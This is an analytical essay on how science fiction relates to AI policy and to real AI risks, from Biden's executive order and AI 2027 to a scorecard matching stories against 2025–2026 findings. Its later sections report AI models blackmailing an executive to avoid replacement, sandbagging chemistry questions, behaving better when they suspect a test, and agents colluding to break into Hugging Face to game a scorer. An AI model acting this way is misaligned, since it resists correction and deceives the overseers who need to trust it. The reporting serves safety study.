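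The experiment is good evidence that a campaigner can't change many minds just by mentioning the Terminator. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of decades of films, because it only reminded people of films they had already seen. If *The Terminator* had frightened everyone equally in 1984, both halves of the sample would be equally frightened and the experiment would show no difference between them. It could also have missed a small effect. With about 500 people in each half, a survey has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points, but will usually miss one of four or five. The result for fans may arise simply because people who dislike the idea of armed robots enjoy films in which armed robots are the villains. The effect of asking people about films first is harder to dismiss, since the researchers assigned the order, but it appeared only in a small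 subgroup and needs repeating.

Experiments that give people a story can find more of an effect. *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, by Jones and Paris, reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction consistently made people more willing to justify radical political action. Those stories were about rebellion against unjust governments, which their audience could imitate, while a film about Skynet shows voters very little that they could do.

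Insiders still believe the films matter. Paul Scharre, who helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is quoted by ICDS (2018) as saying he is "continually struck" by their influence on the debate. He wonders whether people would fear such weapons at all without the films. The Conversation describes research in which pictures of the Terminator were good at getting people interested in the policy. This is compatible with the null results, because a picture can get someone to read an article without changing her opinion.

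### The president's film night

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required the leading developers to share their safety test results with the government. *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien 2023), an Associated Press report, mentions that he had recently watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned", the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

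Two days later Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which Reed hadn't said. His sentence implies that Biden was already worried before the film began, and the rest of the report gives the reasons. Biden's Cabinet had discussed AI at two meetings, and so had his science advisers. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and learned that software could copy a voice from three seconds of sound. In June, before the film reached cinemas in July, he told campaigners in San Francisco to take as long as they needed.

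The order also doesn't look much like a response to the Entity. Boak and O'Brien trace its rules on labelling AI-generated material to Biden's worry about fake images and telephone scams. The Entity does imitate a voice to trick the hero, so the film could have reinforced that worry, but Biden had already heard a real AI voice imitation. Reagan asked his general a question after seeing *WarGames*, but no account has Biden asking anyone to look into something because of *Mission: Impossible*. At most, the film added a little to his sense of urgency. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

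### Scenarios that officials read

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast with two endings published that April. Earlier in May, Douthat had interviewed the forecast's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, and had asked in his introduction when Skynet would be fully operational (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). In February, Vance had told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. When Douthat asked him in May whether the American government could pause if AI was getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, and worried that China might not pause too.

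Some commentators thought the scenario had backfired, because Vance had apparently taken it as a story about a race with China. Others were delighted that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Both could be right, since the race is a large part of the plot. But Vance's answer led to no known decision. According to Platformer, Trump's officials reconsidered their contempt for AI safety only about a year later, in response to a new AI model.

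The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, calls *AI 2027* a work of fiction and not of science. He has a point, since its companies and president are invented. A research scenario differs from a novel mainly because its authors have to defend their assumptions and predictions. Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their estimates of computing power and research speed alongside the story, so a critic can change one estimate and work out how the ending changes. They also gave dates, which can prove wrong. When Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, Marcus reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was furious. James Cameron faced no demands for an apology when 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator 2*, passed without one.

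Krishnan's anger also shows how telling a scenario as a story can hide the forecaster's uncertainty. When *AI 2027* appeared, Kokotajlo's middle estimate was already 2028, and he thought much later dates were possible. But a narrative can use only one date, and officials remembered the one in the title.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Its middle chapters tell a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its company and does so. Fittingly, since Yudkowsky named the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence, the book warns readers that the details are invented and that only the ending is a prediction. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in his endorsement that he doubted AI would lead to extinction,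 but that his doubt might reflect a failure of imagination. Stories are supposed to remedy such failures, but Shanahan was endorsing the whole book, and it is unclear from his remark whether Sable or the argument had unsettled him.

Exercises have a more direct connection to procedure. While preparing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's team ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which players took the roles of governments and AI companies. In June 2024 the American cybersecurity agency CISA brought together more than 50 people from government and industry to practise responding to a security incident involving AI. It held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and the government should share information about such incidents. CISA itself connects this written procedure to the exercises, though the playbook is modest and has nothing to do with machines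 seizing power. None of the films and scenarios about AI has produced a result as easy to trace.

### After the break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and senators began proposing laws. One was Senator John Kennedy's bill for an AI "kill switch", which stalled in the Senate. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) put "'Terminator' fears" in the headline of its report on the bill. The bill does resemble the *Terminator* films, in which Skynet's operators try to shut it down, but the idea could also have come from the emergency stops on factory machines.

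Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chaired a Senate hearing on 30 September titled "Rogue AI". The Associated Press had used almost the same words for the Entity three years earlier, so the language of films had reached the Senate. Hawley's argument, however, was about product liability. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he compared agents to any other product and wanted companies to be liable for damage if they designed them recklessly, and users if they deployed them recklessly. He said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence, and he was impatient with "all of this talk about the end of the world", which he thought let companies avoid blame.

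Other responses also had sufficient grounds without any film. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a campaign group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), an article by a senator, opens with the break-ins and then recommends bills on children's safety, copied voices and electricity costs. Those bills would have made sense even if no agent had ever escaped.

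*WarGames* may indirectly deserve a little credit. Hawley wants prosecutors to apply existing federal hacking laws to AI companies whose agents break into computer systems. Congress passed those laws in the 1980s, when its members were watching clips of the film at hearings. They had teenagers in mind, but a law against breaking into computers can also cover a company that lets its software do it.

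Politicians also cite fiction to play down the danger. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, said in 2025 that people should worry about *1984*, not *The Terminator*, because he thought governments would use AI to control information. Neither work is evidence for which future is more likely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, by contrast, opened a long essay on the dangers of AI in January 2026 with a scene from the film *Contact* in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their own technological adolescence. He took the question from the film but had to supply the risks and remedies himself.

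Politicians evidently don't have to believe the whole plot of an AI takeover film to want safety laws. In The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*, Senator Mark Warner calls talk of human extinction "over the top", but worries that swarms of agents might take over a bank, a water system or a hospital. He wanted Congress to pass safety rules by the end of the year.

### Forty years of warnings

*Colossus* came out in 1970 and *The Terminator* in 1984, but until 2023 no government had an institute to test advanced AI for dangerous abilities. Hardly anyone in office seems to have learned from these stories. In 2010, a government could have funded research on controlling AI for about what NASA spent searching for asteroids, which NASA was doing long before one threatened a city.

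Defenders can answer that officials in 2010 had no powerful systems to inspect, and that the stories helped later, by making warnings easier to grasp once such systems existed. We would expect little preparation before 2023 whether or not the stories helped in this way, so the lack of it can't settle the question. The response to ChatGPT is better evidence, because within a year of its release in November 2022, Biden had signed his executive order on AI and Britain had founded an AI safety institute. That is fast for governments, and we would expect such speed if the public and its leaders already understood the basic worry.

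The speed has other explanations, however. Ministers could try ChatGPT on their own phones. Boak and O'Brien report that Biden thought the government had acted too late on social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake, so he was drawing on a real failure. The British case is mixed. Drezner notes that the investor Ian Hogarth, in a widely read *Financial Times* article warning about "God-like AI", compared the race to build it both to *Jurassic Park* and to risky research on viruses. Drezner thought the virus comparison was about the best available. Two months after the article appeared, the British government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce that became its institute. Fiction helped him explain the danger, but his case didn't depend on it.

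Fiction may therefore have helped, but this is unproven, and it is a much smaller claim than saying that fiction prepared anyone. Biden was already preparing the order he signed when he watched the film, and Vance worried about China after reading the scenario. In 2017 Australia's chief scientist, Alan Finkel, proposed that all leaders be required to read science fiction, according to Orthia (2019).

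## What fiction got right and wrong about today's AI

Finkel's reading list would help a leader only if the machines in the books behaved something like the ones she has to govern. Some examples suggest they do. HAL fought being switched off in a 1968 film, and in 2025 researchers observed AI models doing something similar. But such examples are easy to collect, and astrologers can produce impressive ones too by leaving out the horoscopes that were wrong.

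### How to keep score

A fair scorer of science fiction's predictions would list today's dangers first and then look for stories that anticipated them. Someone who starts with *2001* will look for an AI model that behaves like HAL, and will probably find one because there are now so many models and tests. The list of dangers should also come from people with no stake in the stories. Uuk and colleagues took eight properties from technical accounts of how people might lose control of AI, including self-preservation, self-copying, persuasion and strategic deception. A scorer would have to add more ordinary worries, such as people growing too fond of chatbots.

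She then has to count misses (real developments that writers failed to foresee) and false alarms (confident claims that turned out wrong). Anticipating 8 of 12 present problems would be much less impressive if writers had made 200 different claims, because only 4% of those claims would have come true. Some claims can't be scored yet. Robots have not exterminated humanity as they do in Čapek's *R.U.R.*, but the play gives no date for this.

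A story deserves full credit only if its machine does roughly what the real one did, for roughly the same reason. Sharing a theme is not enough, because a theme like "a machine harms its owner" is broad enough to include lawnmower accidents.

Some stories will match real events by luck, because there are so many stories. If each story has one chance in a thousand of resembling a given event by accident, the chance that at least one of 5,000 stories does is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. Well-known stories are better evidence that fiction rehearsed AI risk, since a forgotten one can't have prepared anybody. A match also counts for less if the AI model picked up the behaviour from stories.

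How accurate a prediction looks can change over time. In the 1950s Asimov wrote about Multivac, an enormous central computer that people consulted through terminals. By 1995, when personal computers were common, this looked comically wrong. But people now use phones and laptops to put questions to chatbots, which usually run on much larger computers elsewhere.

### What three famous writers predicted

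The closest thing to a systematic score is a 2022 study in which the research group Arb assessed predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he commissioned it because people had told him nobody can foresee the distant future. He picked these three because they were famous for entertaining readers, not for having been right.

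Arb gathered about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein and pulled out their predictions about technology. Of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead that had a clear result, Asimov got 44% right, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on the screens of their phones. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky judges the three mediocre but not clueless, though he admits there is no agreed standard for a good score.

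These percentages depend heavily on how the unclear cases are scored. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had a language model repeat a small part of the work on Asimov, and the model agreed with Arb's scores on seven of the ten predictions both found. Spicer also notes that this kind of scoring is disputed, citing a critique by Dan Luu. The objection is that near misses should count as wrong, and that a remark about what "may well" happen can't be wrong, so it shouldn't count as right. Arb put near misses and ambiguous cases in one group, which Karnofsky's percentages leave out. If that whole group counts as wrong, Asimov drops to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. This is too harsh on the ambiguous cases, so the strict scores probably lie between these figures and Karnofsky's.

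The main limitation for the case about stories is that Arb never scored any fiction. It scored these men's attempts to forecast, and novelists usually aren't trying to forecast. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that science fiction writers write about what could happen, seldom about what will, and calls it unfair to attack them as false prophets. Asimov agreed. According to Big Issue's *These are all the times sci-fi writers predicted the future*, he liked to mention his story "Everest", which said that no climber would ever conquer the mountain and came out some months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay had done so. This is a good defence against the charge of failed prophecy, but anyone who uses it can't also claim the successes as prophecy.

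### HAL in the office

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL reads the lips of two astronauts talking in a sealed pod and learns that they may disconnect it. In Clarke's novel, which he wrote alongside the film, mission planners had ordered HAL to hide the purpose of the voyage from the two men, though its makers had built it to report information without distortion. HAL couldn't do both and began to make errors, which led the men to discuss disconnecting it. Asimov had used conflicting instructions earlier, in "Runaround" (1942), where a robot on Mercury circles a pool of selenium because a casual order to fetch some exactly balances its rule against damaging itself.

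In June 2025 Anthropic published tests of what it called agentic misalignment. It gave 16 models from several companies the job of handling email at an invented firm. In the best-known version, the emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was going to replace the model that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and several rival models did so in about 80% or more. Some models also acted against the firm when nobody planned to replace them, because the firm's new strategy clashed with the goal in their instructions.

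The email assistant's trigger is the same as HAL's, including the private information the machine was never supposed to see, but the conflict is different. HAL had two contradictory orders, while the email assistant had one clear goal and an employer who had changed direction.

The test was also artificial. The researchers set it up so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to avoid replacement, and Anthropic knew of no such case in ordinary use. In one version, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in about 7% of those in which it wrote that it suspected a test. Models may behave worse when they think the stakes are real, or a model that accepts a contrived plot may just be playing a role. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists blackmail and attempted self-preservation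 as possible early warnings, seen "under specific circumstances" in controlled experiments. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", and none of the studies they graded scored well on whether its results would apply to real use.

### The robot in the crowd

Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) better matches a newer problem, that AI models can tell when people are testing them. An irritated physicist tells a robot to get lost, and it takes him literally and hides among 62 identical-looking robots. It has a weakened First Law, so the robot psychologist Susan Calvin has to find it. She stages accidents to see which robot fails to save a man from danger. The robot works out what she is doing, behaves like the rest, and persuades the others to act in ways that spoil her next test. She catches it only with a test whose real purpose it doesn't recognise.

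In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, published a study with OpenAI. In one test, a model read that the developers would not release a system that did too well at chemistry, and then got some chemistry questions wrong on purpose. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against deception before acting, and its rate of covert actions, such as hiding information or secretly breaking a rule, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model more likely to remark that it was being tested. Further experiments showed that it behaved better when it believed this, so that belief may account for some of the improvement.

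Asimov understood that a test becomes useless once the subject knows what the examiner wants to see, and Calvin's solution resembles what researchers now want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* asks for evaluations that models can't distinguish from real settings. Thomas J. Ryan's P-1, which fakes its own death, is a better-known example of machine deception, but Calvin's robot is closer to the laboratory findings because it deceives people during tests.

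All of this evidence comes from constructed tests, and researchers disagree about part of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites growing experimental evidence that models can distinguish tests from real use, and that some learn to conceal plans to cheat. Uuk and colleagues, however, rate situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, "weakly implausible". They assessed older systems and a broader ability than recognising tests. Situational awareness requires a model to apply facts about itself to its situation rather than recite them from memory, which is much harder than noticing that a firm in a test looks invented.

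### Agents with an impossible task

The attack on Hugging Face really happened, though it began inside a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), based on six days at OpenAI, reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

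Many fictional machines join forces. The robots in *R.U.R.* organise a worldwide revolt, and Colossus merges with its Soviet counterpart. Those machines aim to rule, whereas the OpenAI agents were mostly trying to pass their tasks. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Fictional machines also tend to protect themselves, but some of these agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

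The best fictional match for the agents' motive is a human, the young James Kirk of *Star Trek II: The Wrath of Khan* (1982). Cadets have to command a ship in a simulated rescue that nobody can win. Kirk secretly reprograms the simulation to make it winnable, and the academy commends him for original thinking. He has the same problem as the agents and solves it in the same spirit. The film presents this as the mark of a great captain, so an audience would have learned to admire it.

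Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives a reason to think that impossible tasks matter more than rebellious motives. He examined 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026. Thirteen of the incidents involved agents that carried on when they should have stopped. Suppose that an agent can't finish its task legitimately, and that at each attempt it has a chance *e* of breaking out of its limits and a chance *g* of giving up safely. If those chances stay constant and it can keep trying, the share of runs that end in a break-out is

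*e* / (*e* + *g*).

If an agent has a 1% chance of breaking out (*e*) and a 1% chance of giving up (*g*) at each attempt, half of all runs end in a breakout. If *g* rises to 9% and *e* stays the same, only a tenth do. In a benchmark that Bouke cites, researchers gave agents tasks they could pass only by cheating, and letting them abort cut the cheating rate from 54% to 9%. Writers have imagined many ways to stop a dangerous machine, but have seldom let it say that it can't do the job.

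Bouke also found that in 20 of the 22 incidents the surrounding system allowed the forbidden action to succeed. The figure partly reflects which events get reported, since failed attempts make less news. But it fits LeCun's complaint about leaky sandboxes better than it fits the usual film plot, in which a brilliant machine escapes a sealed prison.

The incident surprised one of the investigators, an expert, despite the familiar stories. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called it "a major warning shot". She could have learned from fiction that machines might cooperate against people's wishes, but not that they would do so in July 2026 over a marking scheme.

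### Copying, persuading and improving

In Ryan's 1977 novel, a program spreads through computer networks. Whether current AI systems can copy themselves without help is still unclear. Uuk and colleagues found two studies of the question, with conflicting results, so the rating is "speculative".

The evidence on persuasion is much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which AI systems and people argued about British policy with members of the public. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The AI systems changed the minds of 48% of those who had started out opposed, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In another controlled experiment, AI raised more than three times as much real money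 for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

The champions took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had been coached on its methods. So its advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. The robot in *Ex Machina* succeeds in nearly the opposite way, through intimacy with one lonely man.

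Heinlein came closer in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). A computer called Mike invents a human revolutionary, plays him over the telephone and on video, and helps to lead a colony into revolt while talking to many people at once. Heinlein had the worst record of Arb's three writers, with one success in 17 difficult predictions, but he could evidently still write a perceptive story. But Mike succeeds partly because nobody knows he is a machine.

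John W. Campbell described machines that improve machines in 1932. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut training time for the company's Gemini models by 1%. This was a small but real case of AI speeding up the production of AI, and companies have since handed much more of that work to AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that such automation could accelerate a loss of control. Campbell's machines design complete successors on their own, while today's systems write code and run experiments for companies that still set the aims.

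### Love and dependence

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, the voice of his computer's operating system. She is attentive, funny and always available. He is devastated to learn that she is talking to 8,316 other people and in love with 641 of them. The theme goes back at least to E. T. A. Hoffmann's "The Sandman" (1816), in which a student adores a clockwork woman who says little except "Ah, ah!", and he thinks nobody has ever understood him so well.

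When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Some users described the model as a friend or partner. That October, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company based this estimate on users' messages and didn't interview them.

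*Her* gets the main mechanism right, since people do become attached to something that listens patiently and answers in a warm voice. It gets the break-up wrong, because Samantha leaves after outgrowing humans, whereas users lost GPT-4o because a company changed its product. Jonze hardly shows the firm that sells Samantha, even though the people there have the most power over the relationship.

E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) is an early story about dependence on technology. People live alone in underground rooms, talk through screens and get everything they need from the Machine. They distrust first-hand experience and prefer ideas that have passed through many other minds. Over generations, they lose the knowledge needed to repair the Machine, and no one understands all of it. When the music develops a fault, they complain, then get used to it. Eventually the Machine fails completely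 and they die.

The best recent evidence that people can lose skills they stop practising comes from a study of experienced doctors in Poland, published in August 2025. The doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, they found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before its introduction and about 22% a few months afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors at random, so a change in workload or patients could explain part of the fall. The AI was also an image detector, not a chatbot. But Forster described the same kind of loss, and in his story, too, nobody intends any harm.

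| Concern | Earliest strong story | Observed in 2025 and 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown, conflicting instructions | HAL 9000, 1968; for conflict alone, "Runaround", 1942 | Blackmail in Anthropic's constructed tests | Same trigger, different conflict |
| Deception, awareness of tests | "Little Lost Robot", 1947 | Covert actions in constructed tests by Apollo Research and OpenAI | Close match |
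| Agents acting together | *R.U.R.*, 1920 | Real attack on Hugging Face, begun in a test (Wijk and colleagues) | Theme only |
| Cheating an impossible test | *The Wrath of Khan*, 1982 | The same attack | Close match, but a human does it |
| Self-copying | *The Adolescence of P-1*, 1977 | Two conflicting studies, both constructed tests | Unsettled |
| Persuasion | *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, 1966 | Experiments with real people and donations (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Partial match |
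| Attachment to AI | "The Sandman", 1816; *Her*, 2013 | Real protests over GPT-4o | Close match, except for the ending |
| Dependence | "The Machine Stops", 1909 | Real decline in doctors' detection rates | Close match on a far smaller scale |
| AI doing AI research | "The Last Evolution", 1932 | Real but limited use by AI companies | Partial match |

The table overstates how well fiction anticipated today's AI, because anyone can pick out the best story once the results are known. It also gives little support to the most popular films. The close matches come mainly from stories about tests, love and lost skills, most of which don't involve any attempt at conquest. "Little Lost Robot" would have been more useful than *The Terminator* to anyone designing an AI test, but it has reached a far smaller audience.

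### What the writers missed

Fictional engineers nearly always build a mind deliberately, by programming it or wiring a brain. Hardly any writer foresaw that engineers would get so far by training a system to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing. Many fictional machines read encyclopaedias, but only to learn facts once they can already think. *Ex Machina* is a late exception, whose inventor builds his robot's mind partly from the world's internet searches. The omission matters because a system that has learned from human writing can sound frightened, loving or ambitious without anyone designing it to.

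Writers also imagined machines gaining abilities in the wrong order. In the first story of Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), set in the late 1990s, a robot nursemaid has excellent judgment and saves a child's life, but can't speak. The only talking robot is a huge machine in a museum, and it breaks down when the child asks it a simple question. Real systems wrote fluent paragraphs years before they could be trusted with long multiplication. Their reasoning has since improved enormously, but for several years the public used systems that sounded more capable than they were, and people raised on fictional computers had little reason to doubt a confident, grammatical answer.

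The answers were often invented. Early chatbots made up court cases, books and biographies, and later ones still do it sometimes. HAL reports a fault in an antenna unit that works perfectly well, which looks like the same thing. But HAL goes wrong under the strain of keeping a secret, while chatbots have a duller reason. In September 2025 OpenAI researchers argued that the usual tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with any chance *p* of being right should always guess. If a wrong answer cost *k* points, it should guess only when

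*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

If a model earns one point for a right answer, loses three for a wrong one and gets zero for not answering, it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Schoolteachers have long known that penalizing wrong answers on multiple-choice exams discourages guessing, but novelists didn't apply this idea to computers.

Asimov anticipated flattery by AI in 1941. In "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm under the First Law. It assures Susan Calvin, for example, that a colleague loves her. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to praise bad ideas and agree with almost anything. The company blamed changes to the training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Both systems were meant to serve people but put their immediate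 feelings first.

Fiction does include machines sold in large numbers, such as the robots in *R.U.R.* and Samantha in *Her*. But when writers imagined a computer clever enough to endanger a country, they usually put it in a mountain or a spaceship, or under military control. They rarely imagined the same system helping children with homework and drafting wedding speeches for a monthly fee. Because millions of people now use such systems, one fault can cause many small harms at once. Switching a system off also annoys its customers, as OpenAI found when it withdrew GPT-4o.

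Finally, the makers of AI in fiction tend to be secretive or blind to the danger, and the scientist who warns people is usually a lone employee whose superiors ignore him. Jacob Coxon is a real example. But AI companies also publish long reports on the dangers of the products they sell, while continuing to build more powerful systems. Bouke notes that between May and September 2026 leading developers disclosed a series of incidents in which their own agents had exceeded their limits. OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues read more than a thousand transcripts of the attack, though it kept the right to remove non-public information from their report.

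### Confident claims that failed

*Star Trek: The Next Generation*, which began in 1987, has an android officer called Data who can calculate almost anything but struggles with jokes, feelings and even contractions such as "can't". Many other writers also assumed that logic would come easily to machines and that human warmth would be almost impossible. In a 2025 study, psychologists gave six language models standard tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what would best calm an angry colleague. The models averaged 81% and the human comparison groups 56%. In a 2024 experiment, people rated ChatGPT's jokes as funnier than most jokes by members of the public.

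These results don't show that a model feels anything or finds a joke funny, and Data's admirers could say that this was the series' point. But the series also shows him failing to understand what other people feel, and it got that wrong. Heinlein did better here too. His computer Mike is fascinated by jokes and asks a human friend to help him learn which ones are funny only once.

Writers also liked the idea that logic could destroy a machine. In a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, Kirk's crew disable an android by telling it that everything a certain man says is a lie, and then having the man say that he is lying. Calvin breaks the lying robot in much the same way, with a dilemma it can't resolve. A chatbot given the same paradox explains its history and keeps working, so the paradox wouldn't serve as an emergency stop.

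In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL claims that no computer of its type has ever made a mistake. The film doesn't endorse the boast, but the boast works only because audiences expected computers to be accurate. That expectation was reasonable for machines that calculated payrolls. It became harmful when people applied it to chatbots, and several lawyers have had to apologise to judges for citing cases that chatbots invented.

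The mistake with the most serious consequences is Asimov's assumption that engineers could install a rule and rely on the machine to follow it. His robots misread the Three Laws, get stuck between them or obey a weakened version, but they can't simply disregard a law. In Anthropic's blackmail tests, researchers told the models plainly not to harm people or use their private affairs against them. The models then resorted to blackmail less often, but some still did.

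## How to weigh the benefits against the distortions

Asimov was right that a robot might see through a test, but wrong that engineers could install a rule it couldn't disregard. Whether his stories help a reader depends on what she uses them for, so subtracting his mistakes from his successes wouldn't settle it. The benefits and distortions should be assessed separately, because a story can help her find a possibility she had overlooked and still mislead her about how likely it is.

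### What a depiction is worth as evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers have depicted 90% of the dangers that are real and 60% of those that are imaginary. A reader who gives some danger a 10% chance of being real learns that there is a novel about it. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise odds in the light of evidence, multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates:

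(1 / 9) × (0.9 / 0.6) = 1 / 6.

Odds of 1 to 6 are a probability of about 14%, so the novel should make her a little more worried, though different rates would give a different answer.

| Real dangers depicted | Imaginary dangers depicted | Odds multiplied by | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 10.4% |
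| 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

If writers prefer imaginary dangers because they make better stories, as Bostrom's good-story bias implies, then a danger's appearance in fiction is a reason to worry less about it. Someone who counted every story ever published might find that they depict roughly 99% of real dangers and 95% of imaginary ones, since somebody has written about nearly everything. One careful author who covers few dangers but chooses them well might depict 30% of the real ones and 5% of the imaginary ones. Published fiction as a whole is therefore the best place to find possible dangers, but a very poor guide to how likely they are. The careful author misses most dangers, but she deserves attention when she does describe one.

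Nobody has measured these rates, and it would be hard to list which dangers are imaginary while the future is undecided. Yudkowsky allows in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that a novelist's choice deserves "an appropriate weight of evidence". A likelihood ratio of 1.5 is worth about 0.6 bits of evidence, while the police in his example of a murder case needed about 20 bits.

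Some people dismiss the future harms of AI because they come from science fiction. The LessWrong post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* replies that the present harms do too. In one of its examples, the 1958 story "Thing of Beauty", a man enters a machine's drawing in an art competition and wins. In 2022 an image made with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. In another, Asimov's "All the Troubles of the World", also from 1958, officials put a man under house arrest because a computer has predicted a murder. The post also cites a 1953 comic about robots that discriminate by the colour of their casing, though this shares only a theme with biased software.

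A commenter replied that critics who call AI risk science fiction mean that there is no clear sign of the danger yet, and no known route to it without other inventions that also exist only in fiction. They don't mean that appearing in stories makes a danger unreal. In the commenter's view, anyone who finds the danger convincing has therefore probably trusted science fiction too much. The commenter added that faster-than-light ships and teleportation are also common in stories, and neither is close. The post's author answered that some people do dismiss AI risk entirely by calling it sci-fi, and that the same reasoning would have led them to reject harms that have since arrived.

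Dismissing a danger on these grounds requires a ratio well below 1, and a few examples can't establish the ratio. The art competition shows that writers depict some real things, and teleportation shows that they depict some unreal ones. The commenter's point about the route is stronger, and people can check it without referring to fiction. That point has weakened since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face using ordinary software, though a break-in is much less than a takeover.

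### Why an overlooked danger counts for more

Suppose a precaution costs 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100. A company that gives the danger a 10% chance expects to save 5, so it takes the precaution. If a novel raises its estimate to 14%, the expected saving rises to 7, but the company's decision stays the same.

Now suppose a danger has a 6% chance of occurring, but nobody at the company has thought of it. A precaution would cost 1 and save 3 on average. A novel that prompts the company to take the precaution is worth 2, even if the novel is no evidence that the danger is real. *WarGames* similarly gave Reagan no evidence, but it prompted him to ask a question.

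The same units work for distortions. If a film makes a 0.5% danger feel like a 10% one, the company spends 1 to save 0.25 and loses 0.75. On these numbers, one useful discovery offsets two such mistakes. But if the company can afford only one precaution, and the film diverts it from the 10% danger to the 0.5% one, the company loses 4.75, more than twice what the discovery was worth. False alarms therefore cost an organisation much more when it has no money to spare.

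Looking into a suggestion also takes time. If it takes a week, and a real discovery saves a thousand weeks, looking is worthwhile when more than one suggestion in a thousand is good. By that measure, it isn't worth investigating a dentist picked at random from a million suspects, but it may be worth investigating a story with a mechanism that an expert can examine.

### Who hears the story

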